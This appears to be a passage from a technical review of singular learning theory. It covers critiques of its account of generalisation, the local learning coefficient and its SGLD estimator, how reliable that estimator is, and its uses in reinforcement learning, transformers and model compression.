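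The hypothesis doesn't imply that every transition in the posterior also occurs in training. Chen and colleagues confirmed a transition from pentagon to hexagon in the posterior but never saw gradient descent make it. Some runs instead went from the pentagon to a variant with a positive sixth bias, whose loss is 0.06180 and whose λ is 8.5. At n = 1,000 the paper's formula gives free energies of about 113 for the hexagon, 121 for the pentagon and 124 for the variant, so these runs moved to the least probable of the three. The variant does become more probable than the pentagon near n = 1,600, but by then the hexagon is far more probable than either. That change in order is consistent with the hypothesis, but the hypothesis cannot predict where training on a given data set will end.

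### Does the formula explain generalisation?

Skalse attended the summit and five months later argued, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise. A large network can fit its training data with many functions, most of which would do badly on new data, yet training tends to find one that does well. SLT shows that parameters with low λ come to dominate the posterior, but not that low λ corresponds to the kind of simple function that people expect to be true.

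Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters. Its constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has a lower λ here than simpler polynomials that fit the same data point. The example doesn't work, because λ = 5/2 for every polynomial if the inputs are varied enough to identify it. K is then comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients, and each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whatever its true value. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant.

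The general point still holds, however, for example in the model r + (1 + s³)x⁴, with parameters r and s. The function x⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, because the error in its coefficient grows only as s³, and the constant function 1 has λ = 1. Murfet accepted in the comments that such models exist, but replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model, not how simple a function is in itself.

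Murfet then separated two questions that are often confused. The first is how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, which he thought SLT came close to answering, subject to its assumptions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He wrote that SLT was far from answering this, and Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet added that he had met people at the Berkeley meeting who believed SLT had settled the second question, and he said the complaint about how SLT had been presented was fair. Both expected the theory to be more useful for understanding phase transitions.

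One part of Skalse's criticism, that SLT abstracts away from the map between parameters and functions, seems wrong. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ depends on that map, as well as on the prior and the true distribution. But SLT lacks a result showing that the maps of neural networks give low λ to the functions that occur in practice.

Ege Erdil had doubts about the geometry. *My impression of singular learning theory* (2023) makes the counting argument that also came up in the comments on Carroll's introduction, defining a function's complexity as the negative logarithm of the fraction of parameter settings that compute it. One reply used the function θ₁θ₂x as an example. When the true function is zero, every parameter on the lines θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 0 computes it, but SLT also identifies the point where the lines cross as special. Erdil answered that a suitable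 discretisation shows this too, and asked why it should matter which parameter is chosen if the function is the same.

Counting can also predict transitions. If two functions have fixed complexities, the more accurate one overtakes the simpler one once n exceeds the difference in complexity divided by the difference in loss. The geometry changes how the complexity penalty depends on n. In a continuous model, the penalty grows like λ log n because fitting more data requires more precise parameters. Erdil acknowledged that a discretisation at one scale misses this growth but doubted that it mattered for real networks.

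### Large networks and finite data

Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that SLT's predictions may fail for large networks even if training is perfectly Bayesian. The theorems fix the number of parameters and let n go to infinity, but real networks have so many parameters that they might need exponentially many data points to reach that limit. Exact singularities are also fragile. Adding 0.0001w² to K = w⁴ changes λ from 1/4 to 1/2, although this would not noticeably affect learning until there were tens of millions of data points.

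In this small example, the λ of the simplified loss w⁴ would still be the useful one at ordinary n. Vaintrob claims that realistic networks often have no such clean separation between large and negligible effects. One example is factoring a weight matrix into two smaller ones. SLT gives a simple answer if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the others are well above zero. In trained networks they tend to decline gradually, and Vaintrob says the SLT prediction then gets even the free energy's growth rate wrong. Another example is networks that learn modular addition, where another theory, taken from physics, gives accurate predictions without any dominant singularity.

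Vaintrob still values SLT researchers' experiments, but as measurements of free energy and related quantities, which make sense without the singular limit. Murfet had told Skalse that whether the asymptotics apply is an empirical question. The toy model suggests that they apply with 18 parameters, but this is little evidence that they apply to models with billions.

### From posteriors to gradient descent

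Skalse had no objection to SLT's Bayesian framing, reasoning that gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling in experiments. The usual theoretical argument for this resemblance starts from the noise that small random batches add to each training step. If the steps are small and the noise is equally strong in every direction, training approximates Langevin dynamics, a noisy descent that visits parameters in proportion to a tempered posterior (a posterior whose likelihood is raised to some power). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out these assumptions. Real gradient noise depends on the data and the current weights, so treating it as uniform is a substantial simplification.

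In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) instead modelled late training as diffusion through a porous material in which some regions are hard to reach. They concluded that the long-run distribution near a solution is effectively a tempered posterior, adjusted for which parameters are accessible. The ICLR 2026 version adds the caution "if it exists". Such an adjustment seems necessary for the toy model, since training never found the hexagon.

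*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for training to favour singular parameters. The loss x⁴y², for example, is zero on two crossed lines, with λ equal to 1/2 on the line y = 0 and 1/4 on the line x = 0. Suppose a noisy learner starts on y = 0. The valley around that line widens towards the crossing, so noise pushes the learner that way, more strongly the closer it gets. At the crossing it moves onto the line x = 0 and stays on it. For x²y², it would reach the crossing and stop. Larsson derives a candidate for this kind of motion for any analytic loss, always from less singular sets to more singular ones, but does not prove that the full process converges to it. The analysis assumes uniform noise and concerns small learning rates on a fixed data set, whereas Watanabe's theorems concern large n.

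Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, needs its own version of the free energy formula. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved one that replaces the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. Their main condition is that no possible episode earns more than the optimal return from its starting point. This holds, for example, when the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy.

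They tested the qualitative prediction on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner but could be anywhere. Over the course of training, many agents first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 trained networks, the average estimate of λ was about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell at each transition. Within the last phase, the estimates drifted down although behaviour hardly changed, which fits the kind of motion Larsson describes.

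The experiment tested the direction of the changes but not their timing, because Elliott and colleagues did not sample the posterior at different n to see when it would switch. They also chose the settings that most often produced two transitions. With some other settings, agents skipped the corner-seeking phase. Theories other than SLT can also explain why complexity rises as loss falls. Chen and colleagues cite studies of deep linear networks that derive a similar progression directly from the dynamics of gradient descent, without a posterior.

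Elliott and colleagues connect the result to alignment: an agent that heads for the corner does well whenever the cheese is there, so a designer who stopped training then might not notice that it had learned the wrong goal. By their formula, the posterior can favour such a policy over the intended one when its λ is lower by more than n/log n times its extra regret. More data raise the required difference in λ, but a policy that is only slightly worse and much simpler could remain dominant for a long time. For agents trained by gradient descent, this is still an analogy, and Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relationship between gradient descent and Bayesian updating as an open problem.

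## From the lectures to the local learning coefficient

Chen and colleagues estimated λ for their small network with a method that Lau had published in August 2023. The method fills a practical gap in the theory taught at the summit. In that theory, λ is defined for a model and a true distribution together, and the most singular of the model's best parameters determine its value. But someone who has trained a network has only one set of weights, which may not be among the best parameters, and cannot realistically resolve the singularities nearby.

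### A coefficient for one set of weights

Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, applied the volume law to a small ball around the trained weights w*. Let L(w) be the expected loss on new data. The local learning coefficient (LLC), λ(w*), is the exponent with which the volume of parameters in the ball with L(w) − L(w*) < t shrinks as t goes to zero. The definition requires that w* has the lowest loss in the ball, that no equally good parameter in the ball has a smaller coefficient, and that the variance of the loss meets a technical condition. The λ of the whole model is the smallest LLC among the parameters that minimize L. The LLC is also defined at local minima with higher loss, so it can serve as λ_A when comparing phases.

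The first version of the paper illustrates this with K = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. Near the origin, K behaves like the eighth power of the distance, so the area where it is below t is proportional to t^(1/4). The LLC is 1/4 there and 1/2 on the line, so with enough data the posterior concentrates around the origin. Counting free directions would instead make the line the simpler solution, because one can move along it without changing K, while the origin is an isolated point.

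### Deriving the estimator

The estimator comes from Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). To see why its average over a flattened posterior approximates the free energy, raise the likelihood to any power β between 0 and 1, and define

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

F(0) is zero and F(1) is the free energy Fₙ. The derivative of F(β) is E_β[nLₙ(w)], the average total loss under the flattened posterior, so Fₙ is the integral of this average from β = 0 to β = 1. The average therefore equals Fₙ at some β between 0 and 1.

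To find that β, ignore the multiplicity and the randomness of the data for a moment. The volume law then implies that the excess loss t of a sampled parameter has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) · e^(−nβt). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), which gives

E_β[nLₙ(w)] ≈ nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β

The free energy is approximately nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n, and the two agree when β = 1/log n, the power that Watanabe used. Subtracting the total loss at w* from the WBIC and dividing by log n leaves an estimate of λ:

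λ̂(w*) = nβ · (E_β[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

One perturbs the weights by a controlled amount and measures how much the loss rises on average. If the expected loss were known exactly, almost any β would work. With real data and β = 1, random fluctuations are about as large as the term that contains λ. Lowering β flattens the posterior and increases that term to λ log n, while the fluctuations grow more slowly.

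Watanabe's average runs over the whole parameter space. To keep the samples near w*, Lau and colleagues replace the prior with a Gaussian centred there, proportional to exp(−½γ‖w − w*‖²). This penalty has a cost that is easy to calculate for a quadratic loss. A direction in which K = ½cw² should add 1/2 to λ however small c is, but it adds

½ · nβc / (nβc + γ)

to the estimate. Directions with curvature well above γ/(nβ) count almost fully, and much flatter ones hardly count. The estimate therefore depends on the settings in a way that the true LLC does not.

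### Sampling, and what can go wrong

For a large network, the average over the flattened posterior has to come from samples. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011. Starting at w*, the algorithm repeatedly draws a random batch of data, records the batch's average loss L_b(w), and changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2) · [−nβ∇L_b(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √ε · η

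Here ε is the step size and η is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the second term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. The algorithm then averages the recorded losses, subtracts the loss at w* and multiplies by nβ. Using batches makes this computationally feasible, but the samples are no longer guaranteed to come from the right distribution.

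The step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain of samples doesn't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the loss can grow until the numbers overflow. The revised paper recommends aiming for a step size at which an algorithm that rejects inaccurate steps would have accepted 90 to 95 percent of the steps taken. It then advises raising the step size when the acceptance rate falls below that range. This must be a mistake, because steps that are too large cause low acceptance.

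The early samples also need to be discarded. In the experiments on linear networks, Lau and colleagues kept only the last tenth of each chain. They warn that if the recorded loss is still rising, even slowly, the local learning coefficient can be seriously underestimated.

An estimate is negative when the samples' average loss is below the loss at w*, as with some of Chen and colleagues' squares. This happens when w* is not at a minimum or when the samples drift into a region with lower loss. A stronger penalty, a smaller step or a shorter chain can prevent the drift, but each can also stop the samples from exploring the neighbourhood properly.

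### The experiments in the first and published versions

In 2023 Lau and colleagues aimed mainly to rank LLCs correctly. They began with two-parameter models whose λ is known, using 1,000 data points and ten repetitions. For true λ values of 0.17, 0.25 and 0.50, SGLD gave averages of 0.11, 0.14 and about 0.46. The ranking was correct, although the middle value was more than 40 percent too low. For K proportional to w₁²w₂², where λ = 0.5 and the multiplicity m = 2, the estimates were only about 0.3. Part of that error was predictable because the estimator leaves out the multiplicity, which lowers the average by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ). That is about 0.2 here, before allowing for constants inside the logarithm.

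The largest experiment used a network with 1.9 million weights that classifies handwritten digits. Lau and colleagues trained it 80 times with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 80 times with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find regions of low local free energy. Entropy-SGD gave lower estimates, as they expected, though both sets were around 1,000, a tiny fraction of the number of weights. With 60,000 training images, an estimate of 1,000 means the sampled weights had an average loss about 0.18 above that of the trained network. This is noticeably worse for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, so the estimate describes a fairly wide neighbourhood rather than the limit of vanishing error.

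Six months later, in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) conceded that these results did not show whether the estimates were accurate for large networks. They therefore tested the estimates on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row and have no activation functions. Such a network can only compute a linear function, but its loss has complicated singularities, and Miki Aoyagi had recently derived an exact formula for its λ. They generated random networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and the estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely across that range. In a small ReLU network, the SGLD estimates also agreed with those from a slower sampler that uses the full data set at every step.

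Lau and colleagues included these tests in the version they published at the AISTATS conference in 2025, which added Furman and George Wang as authors. The first version also estimated a second quantity from Watanabe's theory, the singular fluctuation, which helps determine the gap between training and test error. The published abstract covers only the LLC and presents it as a measure of complexity for deep networks in general.

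The linear networks are the best evidence for the method's accuracy, but the estimates were for randomly chosen perfect fits, whereas Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all of them. The formula is therefore only a lower bound, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*, so a sampler that underestimated the LLC could have passed the test.

In the published paper, Lau and colleagues also tested whether training settings affect the LLC. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 images with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and momentum from 0 to 0.9, using five random seeds for each setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates. Practitioners already believed that these choices favour simpler solutions, so one would want a measure of complexity to fall. But the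 same choices make training noisier, which can leave the loss above the nearest minimum. Samples can then have lower losses than the starting point, which also lowers the estimate. Some of the effect might therefore come from where training stopped rather than from the shape of the minimum.

### How much of this was in the lectures?

Most of the ideas behind the local learning coefficient predate the summit. Watanabe's 2009 book defines λ at a single point and sketches the local free energy, and the WBIC came a few years later. The Gaussian penalty also had a precedent in entropy-SGD, whose objective is the same localised free energy. Lau, Murfet and Wei worked out conditions under which the local coefficient makes sense, combined these ideas into an algorithm that runs on networks with millions of weights, and tested it.

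The paper and the summit's teaching both start from the free energy formula and use it to compare regions within one model. In his companion post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, Carroll already treats λ as the right measure of a singular model's complexity. The lectures arguably anticipated the paper in this sense, but so did Watanabe's book, and anyone who had read it could have started from the same place.

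The people involved link the paper more closely to the summit. Both of Lau's co-authors were due to speak there, and the first version's acknowledgements thank Carroll and Hoogland, among others, for discussions and feedback. But the acknowledgements don't mention the summit. Neither the known lecture titles nor the published plan mentions an estimator, although the planned sessions on experiments would have been a natural place to show one. The paper appeared about seven and a half weeks after the summit ended, so the work was probably already under way in June, but the experiments were small enough that Lau and colleagues could have started afterwards.

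### How reliable the samplers are

Hitchcock and Hoogland explain why nobody has proved that SGLD works for this purpose. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance in parameter space. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails with two or more layers. There is even a theorem that the version of the algorithm that uses all the data at every step diverges under such conditions. Short chains near w* still give useful estimates, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call this an open theoretical problem.

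Their benchmark fixes the weakness in the earlier test by constructing perfect fits whose own LLC is known. Some are the most singular points of networks with up to 100 million weights. Others are less singular points, limited to networks with up to about 10,000 weights because the exact calculation is too slow for larger ones.

They prefer SGLD with RMSProp out of five samplers. RMSProp adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. Plain SGLD could produce the right average, but only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged. RMSProp worked over a wider range of step sizes, and its failures were obvious when the step size was too large, because the estimates were far above the theoretical maximum of d/2.

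Plain SGLD also gave estimates that were consistently too low at the most singular points but accurate at the less singular ones, which would exaggerate the difference between them. The RMSProp version gave estimates that were too high at the less singular points. These tests all used linear networks, so the errors may differ in size for other models. For a small language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare only how stable the estimates were, because nobody knows the true values.

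### Uses in transformers

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) tracked the LLC of a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, as it learned to sort lists of ten numbers. The estimated LLC rose quickly as the network learned to sort, then levelled off. At that stage, the network's two attention heads, the components that select which earlier numbers to copy, covered overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, each head specialised in its own ranges, and the LLC fell. The LLC also fell without weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, so the fall did not require an explicit push towards simplicity.

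The loss on lists like those in training fell during the same stage. Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis rules out a joint drop in loss and λ, because a solution that is both simpler and more accurate should be preferable at every n. Both seem to have dropped here, unless the period when the heads overlapped was only a slow stretch of training rather than a separate phase. If w* was not near a minimum at that stage, its LLC would also not be well defined.

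In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply the LLC to grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and then abruptly starts to generalise after much more training. They treat this as a move between competing solutions and cite SLT's link between a lower LLC and a lower expected error on new data. That link holds only between solutions with similar losses, because the λ(w*)/n term is added to L(w*) and shrinks as n grows.

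### Description length and compression

Lau's more recent work returns to the idea that λ counts bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect SLT with minimum description length, and the paper credits Lau, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, with the theoretical framework. They consider two-part codes, which transmit a description of a probability distribution and then the data encoded with that distribution. They prove that one such code is longer than the ideal code, built from the true distribution, by only the complexity terms of the free energy formula, λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a bounded remainder. In the proof, sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the model can express is within a divergence t of one on the list. Each distribution on the list gets a codeword of length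 −log V(t), where V(t) is the fraction of parameter space that lies within t of it, so distributions that many parameters approximate have short codewords. A finer list encodes the data more efficiently but makes the codewords longer. The best compromise is t of order 1/n, and the volume law then turns −log V(t) into λ log n. The theorem assumes independent data and a model that contains the truth, and Urdshals and colleagues call the first assumption a severe weakness for language.

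They also give a less formal argument about quantisation, which compresses a network by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of levels. If the error may rise by at most t, they estimate that each of the d weights needs about (λ/d) · log₂(1/t) bits. This seems too low for ordinary rounding. If K = w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the formula gives a quarter of log₂(1/t) bits per weight. But w₁ needs levels about √t apart, and using the same levels for both weights takes twice as many bits. The formula would be right if one could use bits only for the weights that affect the error.

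Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using public checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over selected stretches of training, this number rose almost exactly in line with the estimated LLC, with R² values of at least 0.98.

This is encouraging, because the compression test doesn't depend on SGLD. However, the LLC and the number of levels both tend to rise during training, and plotting the levels against the training step gives similar curves, so the fit isn't evidence that the LLC predicts compressibility better than the amount of training does. Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relationship mostly held but flattened late in training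 for the largest model. When they removed attention heads, the results were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

A single estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a high-end GPU. The estimates are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that these values are unrealistic. They used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 because the setting β = 1/log n was unstable at this scale. By the quadratic formula, directions with curvature well below 10 would then contribute little, which may help explain the low estimates. An estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 also means that the sampled weights had an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained model's, more than six times the increase allowed in the compression tests. Urdshals and colleagues compare estimates only between checkpoints of the same model, and they assume that the choice of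 β doesn't distort those comparisons.
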